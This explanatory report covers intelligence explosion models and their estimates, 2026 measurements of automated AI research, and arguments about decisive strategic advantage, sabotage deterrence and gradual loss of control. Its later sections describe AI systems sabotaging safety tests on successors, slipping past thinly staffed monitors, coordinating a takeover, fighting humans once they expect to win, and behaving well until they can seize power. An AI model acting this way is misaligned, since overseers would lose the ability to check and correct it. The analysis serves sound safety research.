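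In the 1965 essay, which Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the argument is very short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

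Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

Good did not spell out all the reasoning that leads from the third line to the fourth. Suppose people design the first ultraintelligent machine themselves. If it is a better designer than they are, it can improve on their best design, which is itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on. But this shows only that each machine can be better than the last, not how much better. If the first redesign improves the machine by 10% and each later gain is half the size of the one before, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first.

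In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, divided the argument into stages, so that a critic can say which one fails. He used "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one above the human level, and "AI++" for one far above it:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
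4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to design other intelligent systems, presumably including a war or a decision not to build them. Shrinking gains would threaten the third premise.

Chalmers's "soon after" means within years or decades, and his "before too long" means within centuries. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Somebody could therefore accept Chalmers's conclusion and still doubt that an explosion in this newer sense will happen. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, focus on software improvements because developers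 can use better software almost immediately, whereas new chips need factories that take years to build.

### A model in which growth speeds itself up

Economists have a standard equation for how research improves technology, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour, whether people or machines supply it. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

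Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *E*^λ / *A*^β. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because they get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The larger β is, the more labour each further 1% of improvement takes.

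As long as people do the research, *E* doesn't depend directly on *A*. Once AI systems do all of it, *E* rises with *A*. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this gives

growth rate = *c* × *A*^(λ−β),

where *c* = *k*^λ. If λ is greater than β, better software makes software improve faster. The ratio *r* = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, stays at a constant growth rate if *r* equals 1, and fades if *r* is below 1.

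Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent in d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1+λ−β), but this report uses it for the ratio λ/β. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when the ratio does, but the two are equal only if β is 1 or λ equals β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. This report writes ε for λ − β, so Ord's exponent is 1 + ε.

Suppose the exponent is 1.39, so ε is 0.39, and *A* starts out growing at a rate of 0.69 per year. At that rate, if it stayed constant, *A* would double every year. The equation implies that *A*^(−ε) falls along a straight line as time passes, and *A* becomes infinite when this line reaches zero. With *g*₀ for the starting growth rate, that happens at

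*t** = 1 / (ε × *g*₀) = 1 / (0.39 × 0.69) ≈ 3.7 years.

The growth rate at time *t* is *g*₀ / (1 − *t*/*t**), so it reaches ten times its starting value after about 3.3 years, nine tenths of the way to *t**. By then *A* is about 370 times its starting value, whereas steady growth at the original rate would have multiplied it by only ten.

Readers can take this argument seriously without believing that *A* will become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to. He reads such models as claims about the period before some limit takes over. In the example, a tenfold acceleration is a forecast about the world, but the date of 3.7 years mainly marks the latest point at which the model could still be accurate.

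*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random times. The condition for divergence is still that *r* exceeds 1, but the model gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one. As the date approaches, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining. If ε is 0.39 and each improvement doubles *A*, the standard deviation of the remaining time is about 37% of its average, whether that average is three years or three days. If each improvement increases *A* by only a tenth, the standard deviation is about 14% of the average.

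### Why the length of each round matters

Ord's August 2026 paper shows that growth can outpace every exponential without diverging. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, for instance, the growth rate rises without limit, yet *A* is finite on every date. The usual model excludes this possibility because it makes d*A*/d*t* proportional to a power of *A*, and any power above 1 leads to divergence.

AI development happens in rounds. A system helps to design a successor, the developer trains it, and the successor then starts work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes at least three months, there can be at most 12 rounds in three years, and 12 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, however large they are.

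Let *T*ₙ be the length of round *n*. Ord proves that *A* diverges at a finite date if and only if

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, and *A* grows without bound over the rounds.

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example satisfies both conditions. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if successive generations take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, their total length has no limit, so *A* never diverges even though the generation time shrinks towards zero.

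How much each round achieves matters little for divergence. If the rounds get shorter fast enough, *A* diverges even when each round adds only a fixed amount to it, and otherwise no amount per round is enough. Li and colleagues reach a similar result in a model with a fixed delay before improvements take effect. Any such delay, however short, prevents divergence. If *r* is above 1, though, growth is still much faster than exponential, and in the long run the logarithm of *A* is multiplied by roughly *r* in every delay period.

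Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He describes a plausible course in which progress is at first exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI systems take over the research, generation times shorten and the growth rate climbs. Growth then settles into a much faster exponential until *A* approaches some limit and levels off.

Even if AI only made progress ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of change would arrive every year. Ord also warns that a short stretch of data can't show which kind of growth is under way. Monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% might look like the approach to an infinite value, but *A* would never reach one if that pattern continued.

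### Whether more researchers would mean faster progress

An automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of people that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person one working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as present ones.

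Whether so much labour would keep progress accelerating depends on *r*, which researchers estimate by comparing how fast a field's technology has improved with how fast its research workforce has grown. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, but in two of them the 90% interval extends below 1. Tadepalli (2026) compares several published figures with his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

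| Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Efficiency of AI models against growth in staff (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results across the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and therefore an ε of 0.39. Chan and colleagues combine these numbers with a doubling of software efficiency every 4.5 months. With full automation and no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today after about a year and a half.

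A λ of 1.40 is a reason for caution because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Ord and Tadepalli both present λ as at most 1, because of duplicated work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be just below 1 and there would be no acceleration. This shows how close these estimates are to the dividing line, though it isn't a proper correction, since the data determine the ratio more precisely than either number alone and a lower λ would probably come with a lower β.

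Chan and colleagues discuss several possible biases in the estimates of *r*. The historical data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more computing power, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. They also count researchers without allowing for the chance that one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot. Both omissions would make *r* too low. The equation has mostly been used to describe economies growing by a few percent a year, and it may not hold for workforces of millions that appear within months.

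### Computing power, data and slow work

Researchers also need computers for experiments, and millions of AI researchers would have to share them. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that improvements in software alone could not cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this obstacle, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the final training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI systems might find better ways of doing this. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed.

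Data could be another constraint. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems better than themselves. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether they succeeded. AI research partly fits this pattern, since a system can change some code, run it and measure the result. Biology fits it less well, because experiments on living things are slow and expensive. An explosion might therefore produce systems that are far more capable than people in some domains and much less so in others.

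Tasks that AI can't yet do may limit how much it speeds up research. If AI systems did nine tenths of the research work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their usual speed, the process would be only ten times as fast. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite a report by Anthropic that around 80% of the time in sessions with its model Claude is spent waiting for human input. They expect competition to push companies to automate the steps that still need people.

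Tadepalli built a model in which people always keep some share of the tasks, though the share shrinks. An explosion is still possible in this model, but it requires two kinds of progress, and neither can make up for the other. Capability has to improve fast enough to shrink the human share of the work quickly, or that share becomes the bottleneck. Efficiency also has to improve fast enough, because a fixed supply of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

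Tadepalli measured capability by the length of tasks that models complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under his assumptions, each doubling automates around 60% of the work that only people could do before, and the return for capability is 3.45, well above the 1 needed to pass the test. Efficiency barely passes, at 1.07. He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain number from a plausible range. Efficiency passed in 56% of them, capability in 85% and both in 49%.

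He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are partly a matter of choice and the data are poor. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and it treats an AI system with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient. The model is more useful for showing that uncertainty about one quantity, the speed of efficiency gains, accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

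Finally, some steps are slow. A leading company's training run can last three months or more. If every round needed a new run, the generation time could never fall below the length of that run, so by Ord's theorem growth could not diverge. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding methods that reach the same level with less training. Nobody knows how much time these approaches can save, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow steps would limit the pace.

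### Hanson, Thorstad and other sceptics

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the growth argument on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson's favourite historical case was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build tools that help them build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the team never became radically productive, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this was because good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community.

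Hanson's more general objection is that the mathematics leaves out too much. In a real economy dozens of factors speed each other up, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who models only two of these factors and ignores diminishing returns can produce a curve that rises to infinity. Hanson wanted evidence that the loop between AI and AI research would be much stronger than everything working against it.

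Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had done too little to improve his team's own ability, whereas an AI system that rewrote itself would be improving the designer. He also saw no reason for returns to diminish at the human level. He argued that people waste so much effort on false leads and silly ideas that correcting these flaws would speed up the thinking in science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that a person can see a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, just as he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

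Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what Yudkowsky was predicting. Hanson took him to mean that a single system could grow from unimportance to world domination in about a week, an increase he put at more than 20 orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that some years of work would come first, and that the argument would be just as important if the rapid phase lasted two years. This reply makes Hanson's most striking number irrelevant, but it doesn't meet his demand for evidence about the strength of the self-improvement loop.

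The newer models meet part of that demand. The model Chan and colleagues use includes diminishing returns, estimated from data, but leaves out limits on computing power and data. Tadepalli adds tasks that people must do, but not the computing power needed for experiments. Neither includes all the opposing effects, so Hanson could still say that they make an explosion look easier than it is.

David Thorstad, who criticised the shutdown argument, has also argued that defenders of the singularity rely on growth assumptions they haven't adequately supported. He points out that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow component can hold back a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as with chess ratings.

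Ord's discussion of measurement weakens the chess example. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent, and it is often unclear which scale is the natural one. Thorstad's other two points, which correspond to β and to the tasks that are hard to automate, don't depend on the scale. The estimates of *r* give some reason to think AI research can overcome the first, but only if one trusts estimates so close to 1.

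In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) makes a simpler objection, that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in sixty years. He adds that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to $250 billion while annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The falling gains are weak evidence because scores on the test cannot exceed 100%. He also claims that people supplied all the important ideas, but that claim was stronger in November 2025 than it is now.

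### What companies measured in 2026

Anthropic sorted its AI research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and had its own models rate how far AI had taken over each one. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. Pistillo and colleagues put the share in February at under 1%. The rise is very steep, but it doesn't show how much faster the research became, because Claude could have taken over tasks that were never holding it back.

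In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that AI help with the research was probably the main cause. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The estimate also doesn't cover tasks without a clear standard of success, such as choosing which research to pursue.

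Google DeepMind reported in October that it found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, because he was using the term for AI that helps to build its successors, and such AI can contribute a great deal without making progress faster than before.

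OpenAI measures how much time its AI agents spend working. Its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in mid-August, according to Li and colleagues, and 5.7 in November, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Li and colleagues caution that such figures don't measure effective research labour, the *E* in the model, because an agent can be busy without producing anything useful.

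Together these reports are good evidence that AI is doing much more of the research, and some evidence that it has made progress faster at one company. They are much weaker evidence that the process can sustain itself, because a useful new tool can double the pace once without increasing it any further. Chan and colleagues wrote in September that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably approaching it.

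Even an observer with excellent data might be slow to distinguish self-accelerating growth from steady growth. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to tell them apart. This observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows both the starting rate and how much faster each one should come if progress is accelerating. Suppose each improvement raises *A* by 10% and ε is 0.39. For a 5% risk of error in either direction, their approximate formula gives about 29 improvements. By then *A* has grown about sixteenfold, and two thirds of the expected time to divergence has passed. Real observers see only occasional model releases and partly redacted reports.

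### Predicting systems during an explosion

An intelligence explosion would widen the gap between the system and the people trying to predict it. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a three-month evaluation would span two and a half years of progress at the present rate. The developer might replace the system several times before the evaluators finished. The evaluators' own skills would not improve nearly as fast unless they relied on AI systems to do the evaluating.

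Designers would also have fewer intermediate systems to learn from, and so fewer chances to check their forecasts. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Smaller steps between a company's internal systems might not help much if each system were in use for only a few days, because rare failures would probably not show up before the next system replaced it.

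Most importantly, the designers would increasingly be AI systems. If AI systems chose the data, the score and the training method, people might not even know what the training was supposed to reward. An AI designer would also have to approve a more capable successor without being able to foresee what the successor would do.

Pistillo and colleagues describe how a misaligned system working on its successor's training could deliberately pass on its misalignment and sabotage the tests meant to detect it. People already check little of this work. Pistillo and colleagues also report that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them.

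AI systems could also speed up safety research, and a trustworthy one might examine its successors more thoroughly than any human could. But people would have to use today's imperfect methods to establish that it was trustworthy, before the explosion produced systems too capable for them to check.

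## The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

If AI progress sped up sharply, whoever was ahead when it started might end up with power over everyone else. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology or anything else, that is large enough for an actor "to achieve complete world domination". The size of the lead needed depends on the period. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

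The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could be a state, a company or a small group that commands a very capable AI system. It could also be the system itself, acting on its own aims. Forecasters can use a government's history and public statements to predict what it would do with such power, but even the developers of an AI system may not know its aims.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo imagines AI systems taking over the company that built or bought them. The company then takes over its government through lobbying and activism rather than war.

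The argument that somebody will end up in control has four premises:

1. One actor gets ahead of all the others in AI.
2. It turns its lead into power faster than they catch up.
3. This power is enough to overcome all opposition.
4. The actor uses it.

An actor for which the first three hold could take over the world, but Kokotajlo notes that it might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps. For example, a system's skill at mathematics is weak evidence about whether its owner could disarm a nuclear power.

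### What a six-month lead is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive", as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) records. Some arithmetic shows why. If software efficiency doubles every *d* months and a rival is *L* months behind, the leader's software is

2^(*L*/*d*)

times as efficient. Chan and colleagues' model of AI research starts with a doubling every 4.5 months. At that pace, a leader six months ahead gets about 2.5 times as much work out of the same computers. If progress is ten times as fast, efficiency doubles every 0.45 months, and the same six months give the leader an advantage of about 10,000 to one.

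This calculation assumes the rival stays six months behind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even fairly gradual AI progress could let one project dominate. He later decided he had made a big mistake by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

He explains the difference with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. AI projects behave like this if they keep all their discoveries secret and each speeds up through its own work. Discoveries that everyone can use act like a strong wind pushing both cars. If most of the acceleration comes from them, the project behind covers the existing gap much sooner.

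Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and progress becomes about ten times as fast. The table shows the position a year later under different assumptions about secrecy. The third row follows Kokotajlo's example, in which the leader makes a tenth of its progress in-house and takes the rest from public discoveries, and assumes the rival has only the public discoveries.

| Pace and secrecy | Leader's advantage in efficiency | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
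|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 2.5 times | 6 months |
| Tenfold, everything secret | 10,000 times | 6 months |
| Tenfold, one tenth secret | 16 times | 2 months |
| Tenfold, all new work public | 2.5 times | 18 days |

Faster progress helps the leader much more if the leader keeps its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo guesses that a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of an acceleration lasting several years.

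It is unclear which column matters more. A large advantage in efficiency would help an actor outwit its rivals, such as by breaking into their computers. But an actor that expects its rivals to catch up in 18 days has no time to build a new kind of weapon.

### Leaks, theft and copying

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question the assumption that some level of AI would let its owner dominate anyone even slightly behind. They think it more plausible that dominance requires a large gap, so that a system at level 30 might overpower rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29.

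A rival can keep the gap small by training its own model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation) or by stealing the leader's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally place AI companies at security level 2 or 3, on a scale where level 5 means that a company can keep out the best-resourced state attackers. If a rival stole the newest weights once a month, it would never be more than a month behind. Even if software progress were ten times as fast as it is now, the leader's software would then be less than five times as efficient as the rival's.

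Theft may not be enough, though, because the rival also needs computers to run the stolen model and people who can improve it. Kokotajlo adds that spies in the Industrial Revolution had decades to steal from an entire economy, whereas an AI company might need to keep its secrets for only a few years or months. A reader of his review suggested that spying might not speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure it would help enough.

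The possibility of an intelligence explosion is the main reason to think that a small lead could become a large one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) uses this argument to answer critics who point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. In their view, the first country to fully automate AI research could leave the others far behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that very fast progress would also make it harder for people to keep control of their AI systems. A state can't hold a decisive advantage through an AI system that it doesn't control. Evidence for a fast intelligence explosion therefore supports the worry that people will lose control of AI systems more than the hope, or fear, that one country will win.

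### Intelligence, factories and time

The third premise is the hardest to test. Some people doubt it because they think the world is too unpredictable for any amount of intelligence to control. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes Lawrence, who argues that small errors in a forecast grow until the forecast is useless, and that more computing power can't prevent this.

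Suppose that a forecast starts with an error *e*, that the error doubles every τ days, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches *E*. It is then useful for

τ × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

If forecast errors double every two days, a system with measurements 1,000 times as precise as ours can predict only about 20 days further ahead.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that prediction has limits but argues that people may be far from them. In a large forecasting contest, the best amateurs predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. An actor also doesn't need to foresee the distant future to win a conflict. It can revise its plans as events unfold, and it only has to do this better than its opponents.

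The time needed for experiments and manufacturing is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a new weapon takes one year to design and four years to test and build. An AI system that designs ten times as fast reduces the total from 5 years to 4.1. If a rival gets a copy of the design six months later and tests and builds at the same speed, it will finish only six months after the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who concluded from the history of other general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly.

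AI could speed up the testing too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that cheap AI agents are worth using on a hard problem even if each attempt is far less likely to succeed than a good human team. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance and the attempts are independent, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce a success. This works well when a computer can check the result, but if every attempt needs a month in a laboratory, one laboratory would take more than 800 years to run all 10,000.

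The amount of manufacturing a takeover would require depends on the method. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, distinguish disasters caused by one exceptional act, such as releasing an engineered virus, from those that need AI to do ordinary work on a huge scale. Their doubts about robots, chip factories and electricity apply mainly to the second kind. But destruction is easier than domination, which the EA Forum entry notes may require a position that no present or future attack could threaten. A system could therefore do terrible harm without a decisive strategic advantage.

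Nuclear weapons make domination harder still. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

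An attacker would need near-perfect success. If a state has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, three survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only about 5%. This calculation would not apply to a single attack that disabled the state's whole command system, because the warheads would no longer fail independently.

Defenders of the third premise can always reply that a superintelligence would find a method nobody has thought of. No list of failed methods can rule this out, because a very capable system may have strategies that people would not recognise in advance. But that is no reason to think such a method exists for any particular obstacle. The reply is more convincing for hacking and persuasion, which may need no factories, than for finding a submarine in the open ocean.

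### Whether the holder would use it

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world. Its monopoly may not have been a decisive advantage, since it had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory. But there were other reasons for restraint, such as the cost of another war and moral objections to starting one.

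Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that hold people back would not apply to an AI system. For example, few people would bet everything they own on a coin toss that could double it, because losing everything would hurt them much more than doubling it would help. A system that valued every extra unit of resources equally would accept the bet if its chance of winning were above 50%. Whether a real system would value resources this way depends on its aim.

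Even a system with such an aim might prefer to bargain. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people choose whether to trust a system or try to shut it down, while the system chooses whether to cooperate or fight. The system cooperates if it expects to be trusted and would gain more from peace than from fighting. But the game can end with each side attacking because it expects the other to.

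Let *W* be the value to the system of winning a fight, *F* the value of losing one, *B* the value of peace, and *p* its chance of winning. It does better by fighting if

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*.

If a system values total control at 100, losing a fight at 0 and peace at 60, it fights only when its chance of winning is above 60%. A decisive advantage pushes that chance close to 100%, so the system would fight unless it valued peace almost as much as total control. Bargaining therefore protects people mainly before anyone has such an advantage. After that, their safety depends on what the holder would lose by fighting or on the holder's values.

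A state can promise not to abuse a decisive strategic advantage before it has one, but once it has the advantage, nobody can make it keep the promise. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia, for instance, would not rely on American assurances of peaceful use. A government's own laws, officials and voters may still restrain it, at least if it can't replace the people it depends on with AI systems.

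### Losing control without a winner

People could also lose control without any of the four premises being true. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways this might happen. In one, society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable goals, such as higher reported profits or lower recorded crime, until people can no longer steer towards what they really want. In the other, training produces some systems that seek influence, and these behave well until a crisis in which many of them fail people at the same time. Kokotajlo came to find a version of the second scenario the most plausible, and he compares it to a coup in which many AI systems join together.

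In the slower scenario, no system has to rebel. The baker might replace his accountant with a cheaper AI system, and his competitors might do the same. Anyone who went back to human accountants would then have higher costs and lose customers. The tax office would need AI systems to check the returns, and the government would need them to write tax rules that still make sense. After twenty years, nobody would understand the tax system well enough to change it, even though each step was reasonable and every AI system did what its user asked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that aligning each system with its user's intentions would not solve this problem.

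Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing over decisions is not in itself a loss of control, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who claims the loss would be permanent has to explain why all of these would stop working. The baker's story explains why one firm can't turn back alone, but not why a parliament couldn't make all the firms change together.

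A gradual loss of control would be hard to predict from tests of individual systems, because the harm would come from how people and institutions respond to having all of them. An evaluator could test the systems used by a baker, a tax office and a government, and correctly find that each behaves as intended.

### Sabotage as deterrence

States that find the argument for a decisive advantage plausible might act before they know whether it is right. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which a state that tries to gain sole control of the most powerful AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Those rivals might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

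Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such threats are credible because the largest data centres are hard to hide underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the loser of an AI race, unlike a nuclear power that has been attacked, would have no credible way to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their form of deterrence doesn't depend on retaliation, because rivals would act before the project succeeded.

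The researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, from the RAND Corporation, raise a different problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. It might therefore carry on and hope for the best. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, *W* the value of success, and *c* any further cost to the state if the sabotage works. Compared with stopping voluntarily, carrying on is worth

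(1 − *q*)*W* − *qc*.

If the state would lose only the project to sabotage, continuing is better whenever there is any chance of success. If *W* is 100 and sabotage works 90% of the time, the state's further losses from sabotage have to exceed about 11 to deter it. If sabotage works only half the time, those losses have to exceed 100, the value of the prize, so rivals would have to threaten something much worse than the loss of a data centre.

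MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, since developers can restore a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the famous sabotage worm, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. But a six-month delay would remove a decisive advantage that depends on being six months ahead.

Rivals would also have to know when to act. MIRI points out that companies automate AI research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a state's progress warrants action. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes.

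Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line can deter even when it is vague, like the one for how large a cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might slow AI down for a while but not permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They also worry that a state might bomb a data centre because of a mistaken report.

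Doubts about the advantage itself could make states less eager to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare how good each outcome would be for one of two competing states. The first number in each cell is the value that advocates of racing might assign to the outcome, and the second is the revised value. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3, still 3 | 0, still 0 |
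| State races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

With the original numbers, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The revised numbers account for the dangers of a race and the chance that winning it brings no decisive advantage. Racing is then still better if the rival races, but no better than holding back if the rival holds back, so each state needs some assurance that the other will hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead states to agree on a moratorium. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes reducing the pressure to race by making the American AI industry more resilient.

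### Having only one try

People usually improve their predictions by learning from mistakes. An engineer whose bridge design fails in a test learns something useful for the next design. But if people misjudged the aims of a system that could take over the world, they might be unable to correct the mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this a central argument of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into the period before any system could kill everyone or resist correction and the period after. Developers can learn from failures only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second on the first real try. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach to repair after launch.

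The usual reply is that researchers can practise on weaker systems. Engineers can land probes on other planets partly because ground tests reproduce many of the conditions in space. Similarly, researchers can study deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised hacking in present models, improve their methods, and test the improved methods on the next model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that more capable models also give researchers better systems to study and can do some of the research themselves.

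But they add that it is often hard to tell whether results from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. For example, no earlier system has had a real chance to take over the world, and a patient system might behave well until it had one. Researchers also need time to practise with systems at each level of capability, and if competition makes progress twice as fast, they have half as long.

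MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts that AI will pass quickly through the human level, as it did in Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. If general ability rises as suddenly, researchers will get little practice with systems near the human level.

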